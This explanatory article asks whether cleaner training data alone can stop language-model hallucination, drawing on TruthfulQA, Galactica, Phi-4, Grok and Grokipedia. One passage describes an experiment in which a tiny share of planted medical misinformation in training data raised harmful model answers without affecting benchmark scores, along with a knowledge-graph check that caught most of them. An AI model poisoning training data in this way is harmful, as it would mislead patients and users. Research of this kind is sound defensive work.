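# Can better data alone stop AI hallucination? The claim weighed against retrieval, training objectives, calibration and alignment

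## What hallucination is and where data enters a model's training

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. They answer many everyday questions well, but they sometimes state falsehoods just as fluently and confidently, and researchers call this hallucination.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give the example of asking three chatbots, on 9 May 2025, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Kalai is the paper's first author and a researcher at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated the work to 2002. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Llama, a model from Meta, gave "Efficient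 Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. None of the chatbots searched the web, and all three got the title wrong. They also got the year wrong, as the dissertation dates from 2001.

Each of these is a plausible title for a machine-learning thesis, so a reader who doesn't already know the answer won't notice the error. In other settings, the same plausibility makes errors harmful. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research that contained invented cases they believed were real.

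People disagree about what would have prevented the wrong titles. Some hold that hallucination is a data problem and would go away if the training text were chosen or cleaned well enough. Others would give the model documents along with the question, change the rewards so that they stop favouring guesses, or train the model to report its own uncertainty. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call one version of the data view a natural conjecture, then argue against it. In that version, developers remove errors from the training text and add examples of "I don't know". The two camps do not always mean the same thing by "hallucination".

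### Two senses of hallucination

In the everyday, factual sense, Merriam-Webster defines a hallucination as "a plausible but false or misleading response", and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses nearly the same wording. Identifying a hallucination in this sense requires checking the answer against the world.

In the older sense, a hallucination is output that its source does not support. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace this sense to research on machine translation, where a hallucination was a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied the word to any part of a summary that the original document did not support, even if that part was true. Chatbots often answer without being given a document, so some researchers came to count the training text as the source, while others checked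 answers against facts about the world instead.

An answer can be a hallucination in one sense but not the other. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and then asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. The model has hallucinated by the standard of summarisation research, because it contradicted its source, but not by the factual standard. Liu and colleagues want everyone who uses the term to specify what counts as true, which part of that the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Given those choices, each claim in an answer is true, false or unknown, and the answer counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

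*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, defends a strict form of the support sense. It defines hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data or the user's input, and treats plain factual error as a separate problem called factuality. In one example, someone asks a model in December 2024 which city most recently hosted the Summer Olympics, and the model's training text ends in September 2023. The answer "Tokyo" is false, because Paris had hosted since, but it agrees with the training data and so is not a hallucination. "Cape Town" would be a hallucination, because that city has never hosted the Games. In the last example, a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. A model that answers "Paris" is hallucinating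 because it contradicts the document, even though the Games did take place in Paris.

The choice of sense affects whether better data appears to reduce hallucination. Suppose the training text contains a popular myth and the model repeats it. In the factual sense, this is a hallucination caused by a bad source. Bang and colleagues would not count it as one, because they exempt any statement that some part of the training data supports. For the same reason, they classify TruthfulQA, a well-known test of whether models repeat common human misconceptions, as a test of factuality. If a developer deletes every copy of the myth, hallucination in the factual sense may fall. In the support sense, the deletion removes no hallucinations, and if the model still produces the myth by some other route, it now counts as one. Reports that disagree about whether cleaning the data works may therefore be counting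 different sentences.

The two definitions agree more often if the training text contains no falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that a false statement then cannot have any support in the training data, so it counts as a hallucination under either definition. The definitions still disagree about a lucky guess, which is true but unsupported.

There is also a case for sorting false answers by their cause. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar and colleagues (2024) separate errors that a model makes consistently, because it learned them from erroneous text, from what they call confabulations, which are wrong claims that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model may give the right protein variant on one run and a wrong one on the next. They think it unhelpful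 to give both kinds of error the same name. The answers about Kalai's birthday look like confabulations. When his team asked a DeepSeek model for the date three times, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave 3 July (or 7 March, if the month is read first), 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. An error copied from one faulty web page would more likely have been the same each time.

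The remaining disagreement is about confidence. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) would reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors, so a wrong title that the chatbot introduced as a guess would not qualify. A working definition that covers most of these uses is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The last clause excludes openly marked guesses and fiction the user requested.

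The definition of hallucination matters in practice. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a 2026 review of 21 sources, did not combine their results into one estimate, partly because the sources defined hallucination differently.

### From training text to an answer

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are adjustable numbers, often many billions of them. Training is the process of setting these numbers.

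It begins with pretraining. Developers assemble an enormous collection of text and have the model predict each next word from the words before it. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the training procedure then nudges the weights so that the word which actually came next becomes more probable. Multiplying these step-by-step probabilities gives the probability of a whole passage:

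p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

After training on enough text, the model's probabilities approximate the patterns of the whole collection: its grammar and spelling, the usual form of a thesis title, and facts that many documents repeat. OpenAI notes that the statements in the collection are not labelled true or false. Training therefore treats correct and incorrect sentences alike, adjusting the weights to make each one more probable. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a 2026 guide for life scientists, states that pretraining encodes broad knowledge together with the errors, biases and outdated information in the text, up to a fixed cutoff date.

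Pretraining produces a base model, which retains facts from its training text only through their influence on its weights, not as an archive it can search. A fact that appeared in one obscure document may have very little influence. Given the words "Adam Kalai's dissertation was entitled", a base model continues with something that looks like a title, whether or not it learned the right one.

Post-training covers all later changes to the weights. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, usually questions paired with good answers, which teach it to respond like an assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grades may come from human raters, another model or an automatic check against a known answer. Post-training can undo some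 of the damage from bad text. Kalai and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that it reduces the repetition of common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The examples and grades also determine whether a model that lacks an answer guesses or abstains, meaning that it gives a reply such as "I don't know".

Finally, the model goes into use, and its weights ordinarily stay fixed. It may answer from the weights alone, as the three chatbots did with the dissertation. Or it may use retrieval, in which a search system finds documents on the web or in a chosen collection and gives them to the model along with the question. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025) explains that retrieval, unlike fine-tuning, leaves the weights unchanged and has the model compose its answer from the retrieved sources. If retrieval had supplied Kalai's thesis, the model would only have had to copy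 the title. It could still have copied it wrongly or contradicted the page, and its answer would then have lacked grounding, meaning support in the source it received.

The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) divides the development and use of a model into six stages (data collection and preparation, model architecture, pretraining, fine-tuning, evaluation, and use) and finds causes of hallucination in every one. Data is therefore not the only possible cause. But the list does not measure how much each stage contributes, so by itself it cannot refute the view that data matters most.

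### Four ways of choosing data

"Better data" can refer to at least four operations, and they act at different points in the sequence.

*Removing falsehoods* happens before or during pretraining. Developers filter out pages that contain errors, or whole sources that they judge unreliable. In the dissertation example, this would help if wrong titles for Kalai's thesis were circulating on the web. But three models gave three unrelated titles, so they do not seem to have been repeating one widely copied mistake.

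*Changing how often facts appear* also alters the pretraining text, but it can do so without changing the accuracy of any page. A developer might repeat documents that state rare facts, or delete surplus copies of common ones. The correct title of the thesis could then appear fifty times in training instead of once.

*Selecting fine-tuning examples* happens after the base model has been trained. The developer chooses the questions and the answer the model should learn to give to each, and can train it to decline to answer some.

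*Selecting documents for use at answer time* does not change the model's weights. A hospital that restricts its chatbot to approved guidelines is choosing data in this sense, and it can correct the collection without retraining the model.

Reinforcement learning is not among the four because, although someone has to choose its questions, its distinguishing feature is the rule that scores the answers. If human ratings also counted as data, nearly everything that shapes a model would count, and the claim that better data is enough would mean almost nothing. The claim is worth testing only if data means text that a model learns from or receives, and does not include the rule for scoring its answers.

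### Counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

For a question with one correct answer, a model can be right, be wrong or abstain. Accuracy is the number of right answers as a share of all questions. The hallucination rate, as Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall, define it, is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions that the model did not get right:

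hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + abstained)

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version of the test that Artificial Analysis introduced in October 2026, keeps this formula. It measures whether a model answers anyway when it fails to produce the right answer.

Two hypothetical models are each asked 100 questions, and none of their answers is partly right. Model A gets 50 right and 45 wrong and abstains on 5. Model B also gets 50 right, but gets only 5 wrong and abstains on 45. Of the 50 questions each model didn't get right, model A answered 45 wrongly, a hallucination rate of 90%, and model B answered 5 wrongly, a rate of 10%. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy would rank them equally, although model A gives nine times as many wrong answers.

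Bang and colleagues instead divide wrong answers by the number of questions the model attempted, and OpenAI's article divides them by the total number of questions. The table gives each rate for models A and B, and for a model C that has far more knowledge but almost never abstains.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| Wrong | 45 | 5 | 9 |
| Abstained | 5 | 45 | 1 |
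| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Hallucination rate (wrong ÷ all not right) | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Wrong ÷ attempted | 47% | 9% | 9% |
| Wrong ÷ all questions | 45% | 5% | 9% |

Suppose that A's developers turned it into C by improving its pretraining text. Users would see 9 false answers instead of 45, so false answers as a share of all questions would fall by four fifths. The hallucination rate would stay the same, because the model would still answer nine in ten of the questions that it cannot get right. Both figures are correct, but a study that reports only one of them can make a data remedy look much better or much worse than it is.

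A model can also easily lower its hallucination rate by abstaining. One that abstains on every question scores 0% but, as Yona and colleagues remark, is useless in practice. They therefore ask evaluators to report both overall accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions. The latter is 53% for A and 91% for both B and C. Jackson and colleagues instead subtract the wrong answers from the right ones and count abstentions as zero. On the resulting scale from −100 to 100, A scores 5, B scores 45 and C scores 81.

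## The claim that better data is enough

Elon Musk has proposed a sweeping version of the data remedy. In June 2025 he was unhappy with how Grok, the chatbot from his company xAI, answered divisive questions. His plan, which Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) quotes, was to have the next version of Grok "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors". xAI would then retrain Grok on the result. "Far too much garbage in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data", he wrote. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many uses.)

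Musk wrote of errors and garbage, not hallucination. He had earlier complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*. A model that repeats its sources isn't inventing anything, so it isn't hallucinating under Bang and colleagues' strict definition. Musk also asked users of X, his social network, for "divisive facts" to train on, by which he meant things that are politically incorrect but true. Axios found Holocaust denial among the suggestions, so whoever corrects the corpus has to decide which corrections are true.

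### What became of Musk's plan

At the All-In Summit in September 2025, Musk described a process in which Grok takes a source such as a Wikipedia page, identifies what in it is true, partly true, false or missing, and writes a corrected page. TelecomLive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context* presents this as a plan for cleaning training data. Paoli (2025), in *Elon Musk’s ‘Grokipedia’ cites Wikipedia as a source*, treats the rewriting as part of how Grok answers users. Musk's words fit either reading, so they don't establish that xAI retrained Grok on rewritten pages.

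One publicly available product of such rewriting is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok. xAI launched it in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, many of them adapted from Wikipedia. Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found 32 errors in the article about himself, which was labeled "fact-checked by Grok". Adair (2026) writes in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* that seven of the errors seemed to be made up, including an award from Manhattan College that he never won. A second article merged him with a baseball player and manager of the same name who died in 2002.

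Adair says Wikipedia's article about him contains no errors, and Grok's version draws heavily on it. This is one man's check of his own biography, and Grok's version is eight times as long, which leaves much more room for errors. Still, it shows that a model can add errors when it rewrites an accurate page.

The process of correcting data also has to be maintained. Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026) quotes an analysis from the website Lawfare of 34,519 Grokipedia pages with suggested edits. The researchers found no edits that Grokipedia had accepted or rejected in the previous three months. Updates resumed in late September 2026, according to Adair.

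xAI's statements about training leave open whether the retraining ever took place. In November 2025 the company announced a model with fewer hallucinations, but xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) credits the improvement to post-training and is silent on whether the pretraining text changed. VentureBeat's *Musk's xAI launches Grok 4.1 with lower hallucination rate on the web* gives the figures: the rate fell from 12.09% for an earlier model, Grok 4 Fast, to 4.22%. xAI counted the average share of claims in an answer that contained an error, and it let both models search the web. Its rate is therefore not comparable with the one that Jackson and colleagues use.

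Outsiders could not check the training data at the time. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which scores AI companies on openness, gave xAI zero on every question about where its data came from, what synthetic data it used and how it processed the text, as Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* records. (Synthetic data is text that a model, not a person, has written.)

The company, by then called SpacexAI, disclosed more in August 2026. According to its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), the main source was still public material from the internet, which the company filtered for quality and stripped of duplicates. SpacexAI also used its own models to write synthetic data, partly for subjects and languages where specialised text is scarce. The summary lists neither a rewritten corpus nor Grokipedia. SpacexAI may still have used either, because the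 broad category of "internally generated data" could include rewritten pages. Testing Musk's idea would require comparing a Grok trained on rewritten text with one trained on the originals, and SpacexAI reports no such comparison.

### Sellers of data and advisers to companies

Companies that sell training data have a commercial interest in the claim, and at least one of them makes it more bluntly than Musk did. Moritz Hain is marketing coordinator at Sapien, which pays contributors and reviewers to produce verified data for AI. In *Why AI Models Hallucinate Missing Context*, Hain (2025) rules out more computing power, bigger models and longer training, and writes that the problem "is solved by data quality". He argues that a rare fact, one that appears only once in the training text, leaves too weak a trace, so developers should add verified repetitions of it. But even Hain does not rely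 on data alone, because he also tells companies to reward models for abstaining when they don't know, which is a change to the scoring rule.

The data-labelling company Kili Technology makes a similar promise in the title of *Preventing LLM Hallucinations at the Source*, which recommends deliberately including examples of mistakes in training data. Stacy Ayers, who heads quality at TrainAI, the data-services business of RWS, makes a narrower claim in *Behind AI hallucinations*. She traces predictable, recurring errors to inconsistent labels, missing context, rare cases absent from the examples, and vague instructions to annotators. If two annotators label the same kind of sentence differently, the model learns an imprecise mix of the two. She accepts that data design cannot prevent every hallucination, because some come from inherent uncertainty or the limits of the model.

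Writers who advise companies on using AI often use "data" differently, to mean the company's own records, which a chatbot consults when it answers. Gonsowski's title, *Your AI doesn’t have a hallucination problem*, continues "it has a data problem". He also grants that hallucination rates have dropped since 2023 because the models got much better, an improvement that tidier company records cannot explain. Hyperight's *Generative AI Hallucinations Are a Master Data Problem* (2026) blames inconsistent meanings within a company and calls the resulting errors "a logical response to conflicting truths". Master data are the shared records, such as customer and product lists, that a company's systems are supposed to agree on.

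A contributor to Search Engine Journal gives an example of messy data, a sales database that defines a "qualified lead" in three ways, depending on the region. If a manager asks an assistant how many qualified leads the company has, the assistant may give a figure that is right under one definition but wrong under the manager's. Agreeing on a definition would fix that answer, but it wouldn't prevent the invented dissertation titles, which didn't involve company records.

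Vasytė, an expert quoted in TechRadar's *What are AI Hallucinations?*, goes further and advises companies to train models exclusively on their own data. Curtis, a second expert quoted there, thinks a dataset big enough to remove the root causes of hallucination would be impractical. He prefers a smaller, representative set with careful labels, combined with reinforcement, guardrails and continued testing.

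### The argument behind the claim

The argument for this claim is simple and has force. Before training, a model's weights are random numbers and hold no facts. Whatever it later states about the world must come from its training text or from text supplied with the question. If it states a falsehood, that text contained the falsehood, lacked the relevant fact, or included documents that conflicted. People can delete false sentences, add missing facts and settle conflicts, so hallucination can be avoided by correcting the data.

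The claim is weakest where it blames hallucination on missing facts. Someone who has never heard of Kalai's dissertation can say so, and a gap in the training text does not by itself make a model invent a title. Something else has to lead the model to guess. A defender of the data view can reply that the model also lacked examples of "I don't know", which developers can add in fine-tuning. The reply is fair, because choosing fine-tuning examples is a choice of data. But if every false answer can be blamed on missing text, no experiment could ever count against the claim. Its defenders need to specify, before the test, which text would be enough.

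A model can also combine true sentences into a false one. Two accurate biographies and a shared name were enough for Grokipedia to merge the journalist and the baseball man into one person. A defender of the claim might blame missing data here too, since a note that the two men are different people might have prevented the error, but no one can write such a note for every pair of facts that a model might confuse.

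Musk would have Grok make the corrections, but if everything Grok knows comes from flawed text, its corrections may inherit the flaws. The best answer to this objection is that a model can compare sources, and when a hundred documents disagree with one, it can often tell which is wrong. This works for well-covered subjects. But comparing sources cannot confirm a birthday that appears on a single web page, or supply a fact that nobody wrote down or that changed after the training text ended.

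The slogan "it's a data problem" also conflates the cause of an error with its cure. Post-training can stop a model from repeating a conspiracy theory it learned from bad web pages, even if those pages stay in the training set. Better data might also fix an error that arose from the way developers scored the model's answers.

The strong version of the claim is that if developers improve the data enough, without changing the training method or the scoring rule, false answers will fall almost to zero. The model must also keep answering the questions it could answer before, since it could otherwise avoid false answers by abstaining. The weak version is that a given amount of money and effort removes more false answers when spent on data than on anything else, though some may remain. Hain's sentence about data quality expresses the strong version. Ayers's position is closer to the weak one, although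 she does not rank data against other remedies.

One good counterexample would refute the strong version. The weak version is harder to test because it depends on costs and on the setting. It could be true of a hospital's chatbot with a few hundred guidelines to consult but false of a general assistant.

### The rival positions

Supporters of retrieval want the model to look facts up instead of recalling them. *Shining a Light on AI Hallucinations*, in Communications of the ACM, lists retrieval among several remedies, and some advocates even claim that using specially prepared documents results in zero hallucinations. Retrieval competes with Musk's plan, which changes what a model learns, but it overlaps with the enterprise version of the data claim because someone still has to choose good documents.

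Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue for better objectives, meaning changes to what training and testing reward. According to the summary of their 2025 paper in *Anthropic copyright suit settled for $1.5 billion*, a DeepLearning.AI news digest, pretraining produces some errors even from perfect text, and tests that give no credit for "I don't know" then encourage models to keep guessing.

Supporters of calibration want a model's expressed confidence to match how often it is right. United Nations University's *Concern Around Saying AI Hallucinates* urges developers to give models a way to signal how certain they are. A wrong title would then come with a warning, even if the model had no more information than before.

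On the alignment view, the model may already have what it needs to recognise a doubtful answer, and developers should train it to report that doubt honestly. xAI came close to this approach with Grok 4.1. It used reinforcement learning to improve what it calls the model's alignment, and made reducing factual hallucinations a goal of the same post-training. xAI reported fewer false claims, but that does not show that the model had become more honest.

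Others regard hallucination as built into language models. MLOps Community's *Hallucinations in LLMs Are Not a Bug in the Data* (2026) calls it "a structural property of what these systems are optimized to do" and says better filtering or more human feedback cannot fix it. *The Hallucination Problem*, from CASMI, a centre at Northwestern University, likewise describes hallucinations as fundamental to how the models work, because developers designed them to model how people use language, not to store facts.

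### Observations that would tell them apart

The most direct test of the strong data claim is to train a model only on true text and see whether it still states falsehoods. The web is too large for anyone to verify, so an experimenter might invent a small world of people, birthdays and employers and write every training document from that list. Any false answers could not then come from false sources. They might still come from missing facts, so the experimenter should ask separately about facts the documents include and facts they omit. Errors about included facts would be especially strong evidence against the claim. For omitted facts, the experimenter should check whether the model abstains.

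A second experiment could post-train two copies of one base model on the same questions and documents, but penalize wrong answers in only one copy. If that copy gave fewer false answers, data could not be the whole explanation. The strong claim could still be true, because two different remedies can each be sufficient. The weak claim would be doubtful if the penalty reduced false answers more than an equally expensive improvement in the data did. The results would also have to include accuracy, since a penalty can train a model to abstain on questions it would have answered correctly.

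xAI's figures for Grok 4.1 look like a result of this kind, but the company never said that it held the data fixed, so the improvement can't be credited to the scoring alone.

An even easier change, which leaves the weights untouched, is to let the model answer "I don't know". Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, advises developers to do this, according to Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025). If this permission removes many false answers, the model was guessing when it could have abstained. It doesn't always work. The DeepSeek model that gave three different birthdays for Kalai had been told to answer only if it knew.

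When a model retrieves the right document and still answers incorrectly, neither a missing fact nor a false source can explain the error. If such errors are rare, and most failures come from searches that return nothing useful or a page that is itself wrong, the case is stronger for both retrieval and the enterprise version of the data claim.

Calibration failures and alignment failures are harder to tell apart. An experimenter could ask a model for the probability that each of its answers is right, then check those probabilities against the results. If wrong answers get probabilities as high as right ones, the stated confidence is uninformative and calibration is at fault. If wrong answers get low probabilities but the model still gives them without qualification in ordinary conversation, then usable information about its uncertainty was available but left out of its answers, as the alignment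 view predicts.

A model that answered a broad range of questions and almost never stated a falsehood would refute the strongest form of the belief that hallucination is built in. A model that abstained on everything would not count. A model that answered only from a short list of stored facts would not count either, because the belief is about general-purpose language models, which have to respond to questions that no list anticipated.

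## Removing false and low-quality text from training data

The old computing saying "garbage in, garbage out" means that even a program that works perfectly will produce wrong results from wrong data. Applied to language models, it is the simplest form of the claim that better data alone can stop hallucination. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US health agency's summary of an experiment with medical misinformation, assumes that accurate output requires accurate training text. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), a survey of 30 studies, also holds that data quality has a large effect on how reliable a model is, but it finds further causes of hallucination in training and in how models generate answers.

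The saying fits popular misconceptions well, because a model may have read them thousands of times, but it fits invented details, such as the false titles given for Kalai's thesis, much less well.

### How a common falsehood becomes an answer

Pretraining teaches a model to assign high probability to common claims, whether or not they are true. Suppose 100 pages in the training data discuss whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and 70 of them wrongly say it does. A model that has learned the data well will give the myth a probability of about 70%. If it always outputs the most probable answer, it will repeat the myth every time.

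Deleting 50 of the 70 false pages would leave 20 false pages and 30 true ones. The myth's probability would drop to 40%, making the true answer the most probable. A filter can therefore correct a contested belief without catching every false page. Fact-checking and rewriting can do more, because they turn a false page into a true one and keep its other useful content.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, called such answers imitative falsehoods and built a test to provoke them. They distinguished these falsehoods from errors that come from learning too little. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. It probably did not learn that figure from a web page. A model that learns its training text better should make fewer such errors but also reproduce popular myths more faithfully.

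The test has 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would get wrong, tried them on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. They kept 437 questions and added 380 more that they hadn't tried on the model. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. Because "No comment" meets that standard, they also recorded whether each answer was informative.

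The best model, the largest GPT-3 with an instruction that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 20% under its ordinary instructions. Most of the improvement came from noncommittal replies, since answers that were both truthful and informative rose only from 18% to 21%. The human score of 94% came from one person who had internet access, which GPT-3 did not.

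Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a mid-sized GPT-3 answered that it would shatter into a million pieces, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Truthful answers fell from 37% for the smallest GPT-3 to 20% for the largest, but much of the smallest model's score came from uninformative answers. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose slightly with size, from 14% to 18%. The larger models replaced some vague answers with specific ones, but many of those were myths.

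The largest GPT-3 scored low partly because of how Lin and colleagues chose their questions. However, they did not use GPT-Neo and GPT-J, a separate family of models, to choose questions, and larger models in that family also scored lower. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, as they do on most tests.

Later training changed these results. Lin and colleagues later reported scores for four newer models, all of which beat the original GPT-3. Only one of them, Gopher, relied on more heavily filtered pretraining text. InstructGPT was trained on human preferences, and WebGPT, which scored best, could search the web. Anthropic trained its model to behave as though it had been given an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. Without that step, Anthropic's model got worse with size, as GPT-3 had, so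 Anthropic reversed the trend without cleaning the pretraining text.

OpenAI trained GPT-4 against hallucination using data from earlier models such as ChatGPT. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on internal tests of avoiding false claims about the world. Filtering is thus one of several remedies for repeated misconceptions.

### Misinformation in small doses

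*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues (2025) planted medical misinformation in a popular training dataset to test whether bad text does harm. The misinformation made up only 0.001% of the dataset, but harmful responses to prompts designed to elicit them rose by 4.8%. The models' scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so a developer who relied on those scores would have missed the harm. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes from the experiment that developers should also check a medical model's output against biomedical knowledge bases.

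This is good evidence that false training text leads to false output, but it also suggests that removing enough of that text would be hard. In a collection of a trillion words, 0.001% is ten million words. A filter that left one word in a thousand inside a false statement would leave a hundred times as much false text. This comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because leftover errors are scattered over every subject and often contradict one another, whereas all the planted text was medical. Still, a developer would need a very thorough filter to rule out harm of this kind.

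Alber and colleagues developed a safeguard that checks the model's answers instead of its training text. It compares the answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases. It caught about 92% of the unsafe answers, but about a fifth of the answers it flagged were harmless.

A model can also elaborate on a falsehood in its training data. *Generative AI and health misinformation* describes models that add causal explanations and scientific-sounding language to myths about vaccines or cancer cures. Filtering out the myths would probably make these additions rarer too, even if the additions themselves never appeared in the data.

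### What filters select

Developers cannot check trillions of words by hand, so they use automatic filters, which mostly measure something other than truth. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft filtered bulk collections of web text for its model phi-4. Small classifiers, trained on about a million labels written by a language model, picked out the best pages. The classifiers favoured pages with scientific and technical keywords, so Microsoft needed a separate process to bring in good pages on subjects such as history, travel and the arts. They would presumably also have accepted a well-written page with one wrong date.

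Microsoft also collected questions and answers from the web, but many lacked accurate solutions, so it had models generate new answers and chose among them by majority vote. Voting removes random errors, but if most of the generated answers share a misconception, it selects the misconception.

Human checkers would also disagree. Lin and colleagues showed an outside researcher 100 of their questions, each with one true and one false answer, and asked which was true. The researcher disagreed with them on 7. The team suspected that some of these were the researcher's mistakes. But a fact-checker working through a web collection would make mistakes too, and would not have two candidate answers to compare.

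Some false answers also come from text that nobody would want to delete. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, it answered with the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's stories. The model treated fiction as fact, though the stories themselves are not misinformation. Deleting fiction from the training data could prevent this mistake, but so could labelling it or training the model to tell fiction from fact.

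### Galactica and the scientific literature

One of the closest things to a real test of the data claim is Meta's *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022), which examined whether a large language model could work when trained on a curated collection instead of an uncurated web crawl. The collection held 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from 48 million scientific papers. Most of the rest came from code, reference works and scientific databases, and only 1% came from a filtered web crawl.

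The selection seems to have helped. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, Galactica picked the true answer 26% of the time, compared with 21% for OPT and 19% for BLOOM, two larger general-purpose models. Bigger versions of Galactica also did better than smaller ones, the reverse of what Lin and colleagues had found with GPT-3. Both results are consistent with cleaner text containing fewer myths. But Taylor and colleagues also mixed example tasks into the pretraining text and did not separate the effect of these tasks from that of the papers. Galactica still chose a false answer about three times in four, and the team concluded that data alone does not explain why language models struggle with the test.

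Galactica's citations are more revealing, because the model needs to recall an exact title and author. When Taylor and colleagues gave the largest version of Galactica the name of a machine-learning method or dataset, it identified the paper that introduced it 52% of the time. It scored 69% on concepts from other fields and 37% when filling in a missing reference in the text of a paper, although several papers may suit the same sentence. Galactica beat the search tools they compared it with, which scored at most 31% on the machine-learning task. Unlike a search tool, however, a language model can answer with a paper that doesn't exist.

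Meta put a demo of Galactica online in November 2022 and withdrew it three days later, after an outcry over plausible but false output, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). In The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, researchers describe asking it to explain concepts from their own fields. It used the right technical terms but got details wrong, for example by mixing up related algorithms. When asked on the blog AI Weirdness for the maximum power of a room-temperature microwave laser, Galactica answered 11 watts, about a billion times too high by the blog's estimate.

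Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training. She may well be right, and the TruthfulQA scores are consistent with that. This would support the weak version of the data claim, but Galactica still gave too many false answers to support the strong version, under which they should almost disappear.

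Scientific papers contain mistakes and outdated results. According to The Conversation, published research also leans towards certainty and positive findings, which may have made Galactica sound more confident than it should. Galactica therefore shows what happens when developers select text from respected sources, but not what would happen if every sentence were correct.

### The Phi models and synthetic text

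Microsoft goes further than selecting training text for its Phi models and uses other models to generate much of it. For phi-4, language models were used to turn passages from web pages, books and code into exercises, discussions and worked reasoning, then to critique and revise the drafts, partly to improve factual accuracy. This synthetic text made up 40% of pretraining. Rewritten web pages and filtered web pages supplied 15% each, and the rest was code and acquired material such as academic papers and books.

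Besides correcting errors, rewriting text in a chatbot's style makes its facts easier for a model to produce in conversation. Abdin and colleagues explain that if a fact appears only on web forums, a model learns to expect it in forum posts and not in a chatbot's answers.

The table gives phi-4's scores on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MATH (competition problems) and SimpleQA (questions about single facts). Phi-4, phi-3 and Qwen each have about 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o, which is much larger, was phi-4's teacher model, and GPT-4o-mini is a smaller version of GPT-4o.

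| | SimpleQA | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | 3.0 | 56.1 | 80.4 |
| phi-3 | 7.6 | 31.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 5.4 | 42.9 | 75.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.9 | 40.9 | 73.0 |
| GPT-4o | 39.4 | 50.6 | 74.6 |

Phi-4 beat its teacher model at science and mathematics but recalled fewer facts on SimpleQA than any model of similar size in the comparison, including its predecessor, phi-3. Some of that drop may have come from phi-4 declining questions it could have answered. After pretraining, Microsoft trained it in two rounds on pairs of better and worse answers, and both rounds included a small amount of data meant to reduce hallucination. Before this later training, phi-4 scored only 0.7 points below phi-3 on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, which suggests that it still knew nearly as much as phi-3 after pretraining. The low SimpleQA score therefore doesn't show that phi-4 hallucinated more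 than phi-3.

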